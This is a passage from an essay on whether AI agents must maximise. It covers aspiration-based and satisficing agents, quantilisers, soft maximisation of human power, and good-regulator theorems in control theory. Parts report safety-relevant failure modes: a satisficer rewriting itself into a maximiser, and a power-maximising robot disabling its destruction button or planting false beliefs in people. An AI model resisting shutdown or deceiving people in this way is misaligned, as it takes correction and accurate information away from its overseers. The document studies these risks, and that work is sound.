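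For search optimisation, the argument depends on the claim that acting on preferences that fit a utility function is optimising. The theorem cannot support this claim, because it applies equally to an agent that calculates its answers and one that looks them up in a printed table. A householder who compares three evenings and crosses out the cool one is searching with an explicit ranking. But she cannot select the best option, because none of the three is best, so whether she is a search optimiser depends on whether an incomplete ranking counts as an objective. If she sets the same dial every evening out of habit, she has the same preferences but doesn't search.

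## Can an agent pursue goals without maximising anything?

Habit lets the householder act on her preferences without searching, but only on evenings like those she already knows. Some researchers want machines that can plan for new situations without looking for the best option. Heitzig argues for such machines on the grounds that welfare is hard to define. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree, so nobody should expect to give a machine an objective that matches welfare almost perfectly. A powerful machine that optimises for an objective that matches less closely could leave the world with very little welfare. Heitzig concludes that no powerful AI system should optimise for any objective, and he considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient.

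He uses "optimise" in the strict mathematical sense, in which a system optimises if it aims to find the maximum or minimum of a given function, whether exact or approximate, global or local. Making something better is only improving it. His claim is therefore about search optimisation, and a thermostat doesn't contradict it, because a thermostat is only an as-if and target-seeking optimiser. However, the line between improving and optimising is thin. An engineer who raises a gain because the room becomes more comfortable is improving it, but if she keeps adjusting the gain until no small change helps, she has found a local maximum.

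Tan Zhi-Xuan, first author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, makes a broader objection in online comments, calling optimisation "the wrong framework" for thinking about rationality and human values, especially where several agents interact. Zhi-Xuan argues that powerful AI systems need not optimise for anything, though researchers may well build ones that do, because the field mostly understands solving a task as optimising. Zhi-Xuan accepts that a reward function can express almost any goal if the states contain enough detail, but argues that talk of rewards obscures how many human goals are steps in larger plans, for which people can give reasons. A reward may also be hard to learn from. Zhi-Xuan doubts that a deep reinforcement learner would learn how promises work well enough to handle new cases, unless its designers built in a bias towards rules of that form.

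Neither Zhi-Xuan nor Heitzig rejects every use of optimisation. Zhi-Xuan favours planners that search as AlphaGo does and get closer to optimising the desired objective as computing power grows. In Heitzig's research project, agents may not maximise any function of the state or history of the world, but they might be allowed to maximise the randomness of their own policy within limits.

### Good enough

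In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon described an alternative to maximising, which he called satisficing. People form an aspiration level, search until they find an option that meets it, and adjust the level with experience. Suppose the householder scores quotes for a new boiler from 0 to 100 for value and accepts the first that scores at least 80. If all scores are equally likely, she needs five quotes on average and never finds out whether the next would have been better.

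An economist could reply that she is optimising. If she has an offer of 80, one more quote has a one in five chance of beating it, by 10 points on average, so it is worth 2 points. If the time and trouble of getting a quote is equivalent to losing 2 points, 80 is exactly the best level at which to stop. This makes her an as-if optimiser, though she never did the calculation. If an online service reduced that loss to half a point, the best level would rise to 90, but she would still stop at 80 until she learned from experience to hold out for more.

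Satisficing also changes what an agent has to learn. A player who wants the best of several slot machines with unknown average payouts has to keep checking the others in case one is slightly better. Her regret, the total she loses by not playing the best machine from the start, therefore keeps growing, at best logarithmically with the number of plays. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023) measures regret relative to an aspiration level instead. If at least one machine meets that level, a suitable algorithm can keep total regret below a fixed amount, however long the player continues. If no machine meets it, regret again grows logarithmically.

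Other researchers use aspiration levels to get more reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) describes a learner that explores more or less depending on how much of its target it has achieved. Its returns matched or exceeded those of standard methods on a motion control task and a navigation task. This is good evidence that a target can guide learning, but Heitzig wants an agent for which a higher return is no better once it has reached the target.

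Simon's satisficer does not meet that requirement if it is a capable planner. Suppose a household robot must bring home at least 5 bags of firewood. A plan that brings home as much firewood as possible also meets this goal. In 2011 the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to modify itself might therefore turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser can expect at least as much firewood as any other agent, so becoming one is a safe way to reach the target. The robot's goal gives it no reason to prefer or avoid this plan over the many other acceptable ones. Because "maximise" is a short instruction that works in many situations, a search that stops at the first acceptable plan might find it early.

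Uncertainty creates another difficulty, because an agent with a bounded goal may rank its plans by their probability of success and so end up maximising that probability. If the goal is to have the house at 19 to 21 degrees by six o'clock, a working boiler might give a 99 per cent chance of success, a spare boiler 99.9 per cent, and a private power station slightly more. There is nearly always a way to raise the probability a little further.

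### Sampling from a trusted distribution

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which limits how selective an agent can be. It starts from a base distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions human workers take in the same situation. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) says that a quantiliser sorts these actions by expected return and takes a random one from the top few per cent.

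Let q be the fraction it keeps. Discarding the rest makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If harm is never negative, then

expected harm = sum of (probability × harm) ≤ sum of (base probability / q × harm) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

The designers only need a base distribution whose expected harm would still be acceptable if multiplied by 1/q. They don't need to know which actions are harmful, or even what the harm consists of.

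Suppose human installers are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 boiler settings. One setting does 1,000 units of harm, and the agent's faulty measure of comfort ranks it first. An installer picks that setting once in 1,000 tries on average, so the expected harm from it is 1 unit.

| q | Settings kept | Average rank of the chosen setting | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 |
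| 0.1 | 100 | 50.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

At q = 1 the quantiliser copies the installers, and at q = 0.001 it is a maximiser. Between these values, the designer trades performance against risk. The quantiliser still optimises to a degree, achieving about 4.7 bits on Yudkowsky's scale at q = 0.1, compared with about 10 for the best setting.

The bound weakens quickly when an agent makes many decisions. If it quantilises each of ten decisions at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising over complete plans instead would keep the factor at 10, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Heitzig doubts that this is practical in complex environments. He also worries that dangerous ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid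 them. He would rather have the agent pick an acceptable plan that looks safe.

### Aiming for an expected total

Heitzig and his collaborators replace the reward with an evaluation metric, a quantity that the agent tracks but has no default reason to increase. The total is the change in this metric over a whole task. In the simplest version of their design, the user chooses a number, called the aspiration, and the agent must act so that the expected total equals it.

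Take the firewood robot again, with an aspiration of 5 bags. A corner shop always sells it 2 bags, and a depot always sells it 10. It can meet the aspiration by going to the depot with probability p, where

2(1 − p) + 10p = 5, so p = (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 3/8

For tasks with several steps, the agent uses a model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected total it could still achieve from each state, and after each action. These numbers form a feasible range. It then repeats the following steps:

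1. It gives each possible action an aspiration of its own, which is the point in that action's feasible range closest to the current aspiration.
2. It picks one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one and another whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with the probability that makes their average equal to the current aspiration.
4. It carries out the chosen action and observes the new state.
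5. It sets a new aspiration at the same relative position in the new state's range as the action's aspiration had in the action's range.

Suppose the robot can also take a bus to a timber yard, which is closed half the time. If the yard is open, the robot can buy a small load of 4 bags or a large one of 16. If it is closed, the robot comes home with nothing. The expected total for the bus trip therefore ranges from 2 to 8 bags. The aspiration of 5 is halfway between these, so the robot may take the bus without mixing in another action. If the yard is open, the robot's new aspiration is halfway between 4 and 16, which is 10. It then buys the large load with probability (10 − 4) / (16 − 4) = 1/2. If the yard is closed, the new aspiration is 0. The average of 10 and 0 is 5, which matches the original aspiration.

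The design guarantees that the expected total exactly equals the first aspiration, provided that this aspiration is feasible and the world model is correct. The proof works backwards from the last step. Mixing two actions in step 3 preserves the average. The rescaling in step 5 does too, because if every new aspiration has the same relative position between its minimum and maximum, their average has that position between the average minimum and the average maximum.

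The guarantee covers only the average. A robot that uses the shop and the depot never brings home exactly 5 bags. One that takes the bus returns with 0, 4 or 16, a wider spread around the same average. A much cruder agent satisfies the same guarantee by tossing a weighted coin once and then either maximising or minimising throughout. Heitzig and his collaborators warn that such an agent, if asked to restore the climate, might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm therefore depends on good choices in step 2, where the agent can look for moderate actions, such as going to a second shop if one sold exactly 5 bags.

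When a task recurs, the household can correct the deviations itself. Suppose it burns 5 bags a week and wants 3 in reserve. Each week it sets the aspiration to 5 + (3 − x), where x is the stock before shopping. With 3 bags in stock, the aspiration is 5. If the robot happens to go to the depot, the household has 8 bags left after a week of fires, so the next aspiration is 0 and the robot stays at home. If the robot goes to the shop, nothing is left, so the next aspiration is 8 and the robot goes to the depot with probability 3/4. The household is now a proportional controller with a gain of 1 and a constant supply of 5, and the aspiration-based robot carries out its commands.

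### Allowing the agent to fail

The same algorithm can handle goals that are either achieved or not. The total is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected total is the probability of success. If the best available plan succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and the user asks for 99.9 per cent, the agent has to find a plan as reliable as the best one, which amounts to maximising the probability of success. To avoid this, Heitzig has the user specify a probability clearly below 1.

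Requiring an exact probability of success can lead to odd behaviour, though. Suppose the boiler's timer makes the house warm by six with probability 0.97, while on mild days the house would be warm with probability 0.20 without heating. An agent that must succeed with probability exactly 0.95 uses the timer 97.4 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the heating off, deliberately failing more often than it needs to even though succeeding would take no extra effort.

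An aspiration interval avoids this. If any probability from 0.95 to 0.98 is acceptable, the agent can use the timer every evening and has no reason to install a spare boiler. In an example from Dima and colleagues, each desired event must have at least some minimum probability, and the interval runs up to 1. This permits the agent to maximise its reliability but doesn't require it to, just as Simon's satisficer may bring home all the firewood it can find. Where failure could do serious harm, as with a hospital ventilator, a user will want the upper limit very close to 1, which makes maximising harder to avoid.

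In Dima and colleagues' algorithm, intervals can also shrink as the task goes on. An agent that starts with the goal "at least 5 bags" may later have an interval whose upper end is below the most it could still get. It then has to avoid maximising, even where an ordinary satisficer could maximise. The user never asked for this restriction, which results from the rules for shrinking the interval.

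### Several metrics and the first tests

Most tasks involve several quantities. For example, a user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Dima and colleagues represent such a task as a set of acceptable combinations of expected totals. The set must be convex, so any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The agent never adds the quantities into a single score, because the user has built the trade-offs into the set.

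This avoids weighted sums but can still lead to extreme plans. In the householder's earlier example, heating all day scored 10 for comfort and 0 for saving, not heating at all scored 0 and 10, and heating in the evening scored 4 and 4. Suppose she requires an expected score of at least 3 on both. Heating in the evening qualifies, but so does tossing a coin each morning to choose between heating all day and not heating at all, which averages 5 on both. To rule out the coin toss, she needs a further criterion, such as low variance.

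With two metrics, the achievable combinations form a region on a plane, which can have a complicated outline. Dima and colleagues simplify it by choosing three reference policies, whose expected totals form a triangle. With d metrics they need d + 1 policies, and the triangle becomes its higher-dimensional equivalent. At each step, the agent first picks a candidate action by any criterion its designers like. It then picks one candidate in the direction of each corner, in case the first needs to be balanced. It moves a copy of the aspiration set into each candidate's triangle, shrinking the copy if necessary. It then sets the probability of choosing each candidate so that the average stays within the original set and the first candidate is as likely as possible.

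They tested how long it takes to find the reference policies. Their artificial environments had ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results per action, which gives about a million final states. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics, d, from one to eight. The algorithm always tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average, so fewer than 17 for eight metrics. They could not prove that this limit always holds, but the result suggests that finding the reference policies will not become impractically slow as users add metrics.

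They also recorded one example run on a five-by-five grid, where each square changed two metrics by random amounts. Over ten steps, the aspiration set shrank smoothly to a single point inside the starting set. Both tests show that the calculation works, but neither compares the agent with a maximiser or shows that the free choice of actions makes it safer.

Learning has been harder than planning. During a 2023 internship supervised by Heitzig, Clément Dumas studied agents that aim for a given expected return, and described them in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023). *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an account of two months of such work, adapts Q-learning and its neural-network version. The results were promising on slot-machine problems but fell short in more complex settings. Heitzig's team then turned to planning with a known world model, because many of the difficulties came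 from the learning algorithms and had little to do with aspirations.

Part of the difficulty may be that an aspiring agent needs more accurate estimates than a maximiser. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the depot sells 12 bags instead of 10. It goes there with probability (5 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.3 and brings home 4.4 bags on average instead of 5. A maximising robot with the same false belief would still choose correctly, because it only has to know that the depot sells more than the shop. The household's weekly correction would limit the aspiring robot's error, but a learner that handles a long task without such correction needs accurate estimates.

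### Where optimisation comes back

The planning algorithm needs the highest and lowest totals it could achieve. The basic version finds them by working out the policies that would maximise and minimise the total, which is optimisation by Heitzig's own strict definition. His team avoids the contradiction by reserving the word "maximiser" for an agent that finds the best action and then takes it. The firewood robot is not a maximiser in this sense, because it works out how to get as much wood as possible but doesn't do it.

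Knowing the maximising policy still brings some risk, because someone could turn the robot into a maximiser by changing its aspiration from 5 to the top of the range. The algorithm can also move the aspiration to one end of a range itself. If an action could bring home anything from 6 to 10 bags, step 1 raises an aspiration of 5 to 6, the bottom of that range. If the robot then takes that action, it must buy as few bags as it can from there on. If the aspiration were above the range, the robot would have to buy as many as it can.

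This use of optimisation is avoidable, though, because the guarantee holds for any two reference policies whose expected totals lie on either side of the aspiration. A designer could use two moderate policies that bring home 3 and 7 bags, and the agent would never learn how to get 10. In the version for several metrics, the guarantee also holds for any reference policies whose triangle overlaps the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues find these policies by repeatedly choosing the action that points most nearly in a desired direction, which is convenient but not necessary.

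Choosing among acceptable actions is a harder problem. If several actions meet the aspiration, a designer will want the safest one, but minimising a safety measure to find it is optimisation again. Because such a measure can also be faulty, Dima and colleagues advise against minimising it. They suggest adding up the safety measures to get a loss and choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × loss). For two actions with losses of 1 and 2, the safer action has a probability of 73 per cent when β = 1 and 99 per cent when β = 5. A higher β brings the agent closer to a minimiser, so someone has to decide how far to trust the measures.

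Calculating one of the measures requires maximisation. Dima and colleagues define the disordering potential of a state as the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause from there, whether deliberately or by breaking down. To calculate it, the agent works out the policy that would make the future as random as possible. As with the extreme policy it works out for the feasible range, the agent does not follow this policy. Instead, it tends to avoid states from which the policy could make the future very unpredictable.

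Training can reintroduce optimisation at an earlier stage. *Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing* observes that people accept behaviour that is good enough. For example, a novice who lands a simulated lunar lander without crashing may be content with a slow and jerky descent. The method trains a policy to maximise the likelihood that its behaviour would satisfy the person who gave the demonstration. Heitzig's limit on the probability of success excludes this maximisation, even though the standard being met is a satisficing one.

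Heitzig's team proposes a design in which programmers write the decision algorithm by hand and can check its properties, while learning only improves the world model. Training that model would still minimise prediction errors, so the agent as a whole would depend on optimisation. This is less worrying for their purpose, since an accurate forecast doesn't favour any state of the world. They also leave open what happens if an aspiration-based agent hires or builds a maximiser. An upper limit on the total rules out a helper that collects firewood without end, but not one that maximises some other quantity along the way.

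### Softly maximising human power

Heitzig's more recent work has an explicit objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The agent does not guess which goals a person actually has. For each goal that she might have, it estimates how likely she would be to achieve it, and then calculates

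power = log₂ of the sum of (probability of achieving each goal)²

Someone who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Suppose instead that she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. She can then bring about any one of the four outcomes with probability one half. The squares of these four probabilities add up to 1, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives more power to someone who can bring about outcomes reliably.

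The measure also accounts for people's mistakes, so more options help only as long as people can handle them. If the human's rationality parameter is 2, the ideal number of options is about e² − 1, or six. An agent maximising the older measure that Heitzig and Potham criticise would offer as many as possible.

To combine several people's power, the agent adds up 2^(−power) for each person and negates the sum. Two people with 1 bit each score −(0.5 + 0.5) = −1. If the agent reduces one of them to 0 bits, the score falls below −1 however much power it gives the other, which protects each person's last real choice. The agent's reward at each step is based on this score, and its long-term value is a discounted return, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

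The agent maximises this return only softly. All the values are negative, and it chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−value)^(−β). If two actions have values of −1 and −2, the first is 2^β times as likely as the second. The agent chooses between them at random when β = 0 and takes the better one 97 per cent of the time when β = 5. As β grows, it approaches an ordinary maximiser. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite to keep the agent exploring, and because their measure may miss important aspects of power that full maximisation could damage.

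They tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separates a human from a goal that the robot doesn't know. In all five training runs, with β raised gradually from 1 to 5, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an agent can help someone without knowing what she wants. But the test involved only one human in one tiny environment, and opening the only door is an unusually clear way to increase her options.

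An aspiration-based agent would have needed an instruction to open the door. The power objective gave the robot a reason to act without one, but it also brought back much of what Heitzig had set out to avoid. His first rule for non-optimising agents was never to try to optimise behaviour with regard to any metric, and the power measure is a function of the state of the world. The softness makes the agent sometimes choose an action that scores worse, but the agent still has the objective.

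A soft maximiser also gives weaker protection than a quantiliser. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 never makes an action more than ten times as likely as the trusted distribution does, whereas a soft maximiser has no such limit. If a mistake in the measure gives one action a value of −1 and all the others −100, at β = 5 the soft maximiser is ten billion times as likely to choose that action as any one of the others.

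Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, call β the "degree of maximization" and say that choosing it involves a trade-off similar to the one in utility maximisation. They derive most of the formulas from explicit conditions, such as that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement. In their analysis, if a human gives a wrong command or confirmation 10 per cent of the time, the agent does best by asking for one confirmation before it obeys. This raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96.

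Other consequences are less welcome. For most settings of the model, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot can never help again. It leaves a pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or considers its own help too valuable. Heitzig and Potham say the robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this increased their power overall. They are unsure whether to call such effects undesirable, since they occur only when they raise the measure. That reasoning assumes the measure is right, but β was kept finite because the measure may be wrong.

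This retreat doesn't show that aspirations cannot work. Heitzig and Potham avoid trying to define welfare, which was the starting point of Heitzig's argument, and they mention another way to use their measure. The agent could treat human power as a constraint, for example by never letting it fall below its initial level while pursuing some other task. They warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy, and they analyse only soft maximisation. Where the constraint is feasible, though, an aspiration-based agent could adopt it as one more condition. The agent would then have a floor for human power and a range for its task, and would not need to maximise either.

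## How far can control go without a model of the world or a search over plans?

Heitzig's aspiration-based robot needs a model of the world before it can act, to predict how much firewood each action could bring home. Followers of Powers hold that organisms mostly manage without such a model. In their view, a control system doesn't have to predict anything, represent its surroundings or calculate utilities.

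The integral controller in the heated room supports them, since it corrects for a cold front without information about the walls or the weather. People who steady a cursor against an invisible disturbance do something similar. In both cases the error is always visible, corrections take effect quickly, and mistakes do no lasting harm.

Even here, the design contains some knowledge of the world. The engineer has to know that heating raises the temperature, since a loop with the wrong sign drives the room away from its setpoint. She also has to choose a gain that suits the room, and delayed readings narrow the range that works. With an up-to-date thermometer, the proportional controller is stable at any gain from 0 up to 1.9. If the reading is one step old, the limit falls to 1, and if it is two steps old, to about 0.65. A controller with a model can avoid much of this loss by calculating the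 current temperature from the old reading, the heat it has supplied since, the leak and the outdoor temperature.

### Acting before the error

Feedback also acts only after an error has occurred. When the cold front arrives, the integral controller is still supplying 1 degree per step while the walls lose 2, so the room drops to 19 before the heating increases. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this kind of regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior" for that reason. In their example, a cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools, but this reflex is only a reserve. When an icy wind blows on the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold.

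A heater could do the same with an outdoor thermometer. If it uses the correct leak rate, a tenth of the gap per step, it doubles its output as soon as the front arrives and the room stays at 20. If it uses 0.08 instead and has no feedback, the room settles at 16. The integral controller is slower but brings the room back to 20 whatever the leak rate. The cow has both systems, which is better than either alone.

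Even readers sympathetic to Powers concede that gambles and decisions that require looking ahead are harder to fit into a control framework. One suggestion is to make the controlled quantity a probability distribution over outcomes. A simulator inside the agent predicts the distribution each plan would produce, and the error is the distance between the predicted and desired distributions. The agent keeps the best plan found so far, replaces it whenever a simulated plan has a smaller error, and stops searching after a while. It can start acting on a mediocre plan and improve it later. It also tends to stay with whichever plan came first, much as people overvalue what they already own.

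To compare distributions, such an agent needs a rule for scoring them. Suppose one heater always brings the room to 18 degrees, while another brings it to 20 or 17 with equal probability. If the score is the average distance from a target of 20, the second heater scores better, with 1.5 against 2. If it is the average squared distance, the first scores better, with 4 against 4.5. The scoring rule therefore determines the agent's attitude to risk, as a utility function does. An agent that simulates plans and keeps the one with the best score is a search optimiser, even if we call the score an error.

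### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby thought they had proved that every successful regulator needs a model. Their theorem concerns a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. They count regulation as successful when the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, is as low as possible.

Suppose a regulator leaves a house warm on 70 per cent of evenings and cool on 30 per cent, so that the outcomes have an entropy of 0.88 bits. On mild evenings, which are a fifth of the total, it tosses a coin between an action that makes the house warm and one that makes it cool. If it always chose the first action on those evenings, the house would be warm on 80 per cent of all evenings and the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits. In general, a regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It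 may mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but it does not need to. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds to each state with one fixed action.

This is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that takes the same action in every state also counts as a model by this definition. A house that is always freezing has an entropy of zero, so low entropy doesn't guarantee success. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's full state, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it.

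John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds conditions under which an optimal regulator must store something that deserves to be called a model. Information has to arrive in at least two parts, so that the regulator must remember the first until it decides. The regulator must store no more information than it needs. The later information must be able to determine which of many different tasks the regulator faces.

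A heater that reads a forecast in the morning and acts in the evening shows why the last condition matters. If its only task is to drain the pipes when frost is more likely than not, it needs to store only a yes or a no. But if the evening's instructions can set any threshold, such as "drain them if the chance of frost is above 30 per cent", it has to store the probability itself. Some threshold lies between any two different probabilities, and a heater that stored both in the same way would get one of them wrong at that threshold. In Wentworth's theorem, the stored information is likewise equivalent to the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given what the regulator has observed.

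Wentworth changed the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility. He was unsure whether the simpler parts of his argument also held for entropy when the regulator has imperfect information about the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for that case. But the main result still requires optimal decisions and the smallest possible memory. An ordinary thermostat meets neither condition, and it has only one task.

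### What the running total represents

The thermostat's running total of past errors may be a model in another sense. Once the room has settled at 20 degrees, the total equals 20 minus the outdoor temperature, so someone who could read only the total could work out the outdoor temperature.

This is an example of the internal model principle, which the control theorists Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Its central claim is that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of disturbances contains a model of whatever produces them, and can use that model to generate signals that cancel them (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*).

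To cancel a constant disturbance, the controller needs only a part that can hold a constant value, and the running total does this. If the outdoor temperature falls by 1 degree per step, the heating has to grow by 0.1 per step. The total grows that fast only while the error is 1 degree, so the room stays at 19. A second total that adds up the values of the first would remove this error, because it can keep growing when the error is zero. To cancel a regular cycle of warm days and cold nights, the controller would need a part that can produce a 24-hour wave by itself.

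The principle assumes that the source of the disturbances runs independently of the controller, which is true of the weather but not of a chess opponent, who responds to every move. It also assumes that the whole system reaches its target from any starting point and stays there. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the other technical assumptions difficult to motivate. They also prove that an observer can interpret any controller with such a model as holding beliefs and updating them, though only in a very simple way. For example, when the total has settled at 10, an observer can interpret the controller as believing that the air outside is at 10 degrees and will stay there, and as learning nothing more from the thermometer.

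*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends this to every successful regulator. An observer decides which combined states of agent and environment count as good, such as those with a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting states, the combined state stays good for ever. The observer then takes the set of combined states that the system never leaves and lists, for each state of the agent, the environment states that can occur with it. If we treat these lists as the agent's beliefs, they always change in a way that fits its actions and observations.

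This holds even for a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one, unchanging belief. A detective questioning witnesses also has beliefs under this definition, but hers change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies the goal and the interpretation, and that the resulting model may be trivial. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Their theorem is compatible with the simple artificial creatures that carry out tasks with no apparent model, and with what Powers's followers claim about thermostats.

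Part of this dispute is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term surprisingly ambiguous even within AI, where people use it for video generators, learned simulators and several kinds of predictive model. A running total from which we can infer the weather is a model in a weak sense, but it can't predict what would happen if someone opened a window.

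### Agents with many goals

Richens and his co-authors use a stronger definition, in which a world model gives the approximate probability of each possible next state after any action in any state. That is enough to simulate the environment. They ask whether an agent can be general without such a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it can, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it.

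Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and each of which it can reach from any other. The rules of the environment never change. Someone gives the agent a goal made up of sub-goals, such as "light the boiler, then warm the lounge", or a choice between two such sequences. The agent must be competent at all goals with up to n sub-goals, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who knows only how the agent would act on each goal can then estimate every transition probability P, with

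error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer either-or goals. Suppose a boiler lights on 80 per cent of attempts, but the observer doesn't know this. She asks the agent to bet, by its first action, on whether the boiler will light at most 50 times in the next 100 attempts or more often than that. A competent agent bets on more. She repeats the question with 60, 70 and so on, and the agent changes its bet near 80. For this boiler, the theorem limits the error as follows:

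| Largest number of sub-goals, n | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does as well as possible (δ = 0) | 0.18 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| Agent does at least half as well (δ = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.025 |

Even an unreliable agent must therefore contain accurate information about the boiler if it can handle long enough tasks. Rare events are an exception. At n = 101, the error limit for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0045, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about the event.

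The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only their next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be learned from its choices. A thermostat, which has one goal and responds to the present error, is much closer to this case than to the general agent. So the theorem doesn't contradict Powers's followers about simple loops, but it counts against extending their claim to everything a person can do.

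In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered models that were accurate on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to somewhat less general agents.

Neither result shows that an agent uses its model to plan. A hypothetical table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, since an observer could query it in the same way. Such a table would contain a world model without searching over plans.

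### Following the error or exploring

Byrnes instead distinguishes between convex and non-convex problems. His example of a convex one is choosing how much stock to keep in a warehouse. Too much is wasteful, too little is risky, and the best amount lies in between. He thinks the body's regulation of sweating and heat production is similar. His non-convex examples are winning at chess and making a billion dollars, which require planning and creative exploration of different strategies.

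In a convex problem, a compromise halfway between two options is never worse than the average of the two. An agent therefore can't get stuck at an answer that is better only than those nearby, and it will approach the best answer if it keeps taking small steps that improve its result. A car heading for an obstacle has a non-convex problem, because it can pass safely on the left or the right but would crash if it steered halfway between. A chess player may have to give up her queen to win, and a founder may have to spend her savings before she earns anything. A controller that tried to reduce its shortage of pieces or money at every step would not make either sacrifice.

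Whether reducing the error leads to the goal also depends on which error the controller measures. Suppose a mouse smells food 2 metres away behind a wall, and the way round is 6 metres long. If the mouse always reduces the straight-line distance, it gets stuck at the wall. If it reduces the distance it still has to walk, every step along the route lowers the error, so a very simple controller will reach the food. But the mouse first has to learn those walking distances by exploring, or work them out from a map. A value function in reinforcement learning can likewise give a high value to a position that looks worse but leads somewhere better. Exploration during training can thus replace search when the mouse acts, at least in mazes like those it already knows.

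An agent can also explore without a model. Ashby's homeostat did so by changing its settings at random until one worked. With ten on-off switches and a single working combination, this takes 1,024 tries on average. A laboratory machine may be able to fail that often, but a founder who risks bankruptcy with each attempt can't. When failed attempts do serious damage, selection needs a model so that most of the mistakes can be made in imagination.

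### Searching inside the loop

Model predictive control puts a search inside a feedback loop. At every step, the controller measures the current state and uses a model to find the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome over the next several steps. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and replans. Belousov and colleagues' simulated catcher worked this way.

Suppose the room has cooled to 16 degrees while the householder is out, and she wants it at 20 when she returns in four steps. The outdoor temperature is 10, and the heater can add at most 2 degrees per step. If an ordinary thermostat gets its new setpoint only when she walks in, she has to wait about four steps for a warm room. A predictive controller that minimises fuel use plans to add 0.88 degrees in the first step and 2 in each of the other three, because heat supplied early has more time to leak away.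 The room should then warm to 16.3, 17.7, 18.9 and 20 degrees. If the sun unexpectedly warms it by half a degree in the first step, the controller replans and adds 1.55 degrees in the second step instead of 2.

This machine is both a feedback controller and a search optimiser, so the two categories overlap. The search in this example is easy because the problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can improve one plan until no change helps. In the example of the car and the obstacle, the controller would have to consider at least one plan for each side of the obstacle.

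Searching takes time, and the state changes while the search runs. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse this for AI systems that work inside control loops. They distinguish five levels of authority. At the first level, the system follows a fixed control law. At the second it may adjust its parameters, at the third switch between strategies, at the fourth rearrange its components, and at the fifth revise its goals. A system at the third level might use an ordinary feedback controller until the predicted error passes a threshold, and then call a planning tool.

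Each mechanism can be stable alone, but Eslami and Yu find that the combination may be unstable, particularly when the system switches often and its decisions arrive late. A simple version of this problem occurs in the heated room, where a one-step delay nearly halves the highest stable gain. An engineer can reduce the risk of instability by having a slow planner choose the setpoints and a fast loop hold them, much as the higher loops in Powers's hierarchy set targets for the lower ones.

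### Does greater capability lead to search?

A controller can become more precise at a single task without searching over plans. A better thermometer, a stronger heater and a well-chosen gain will improve a thermostat, while adding a planner that responds late can make it worse.

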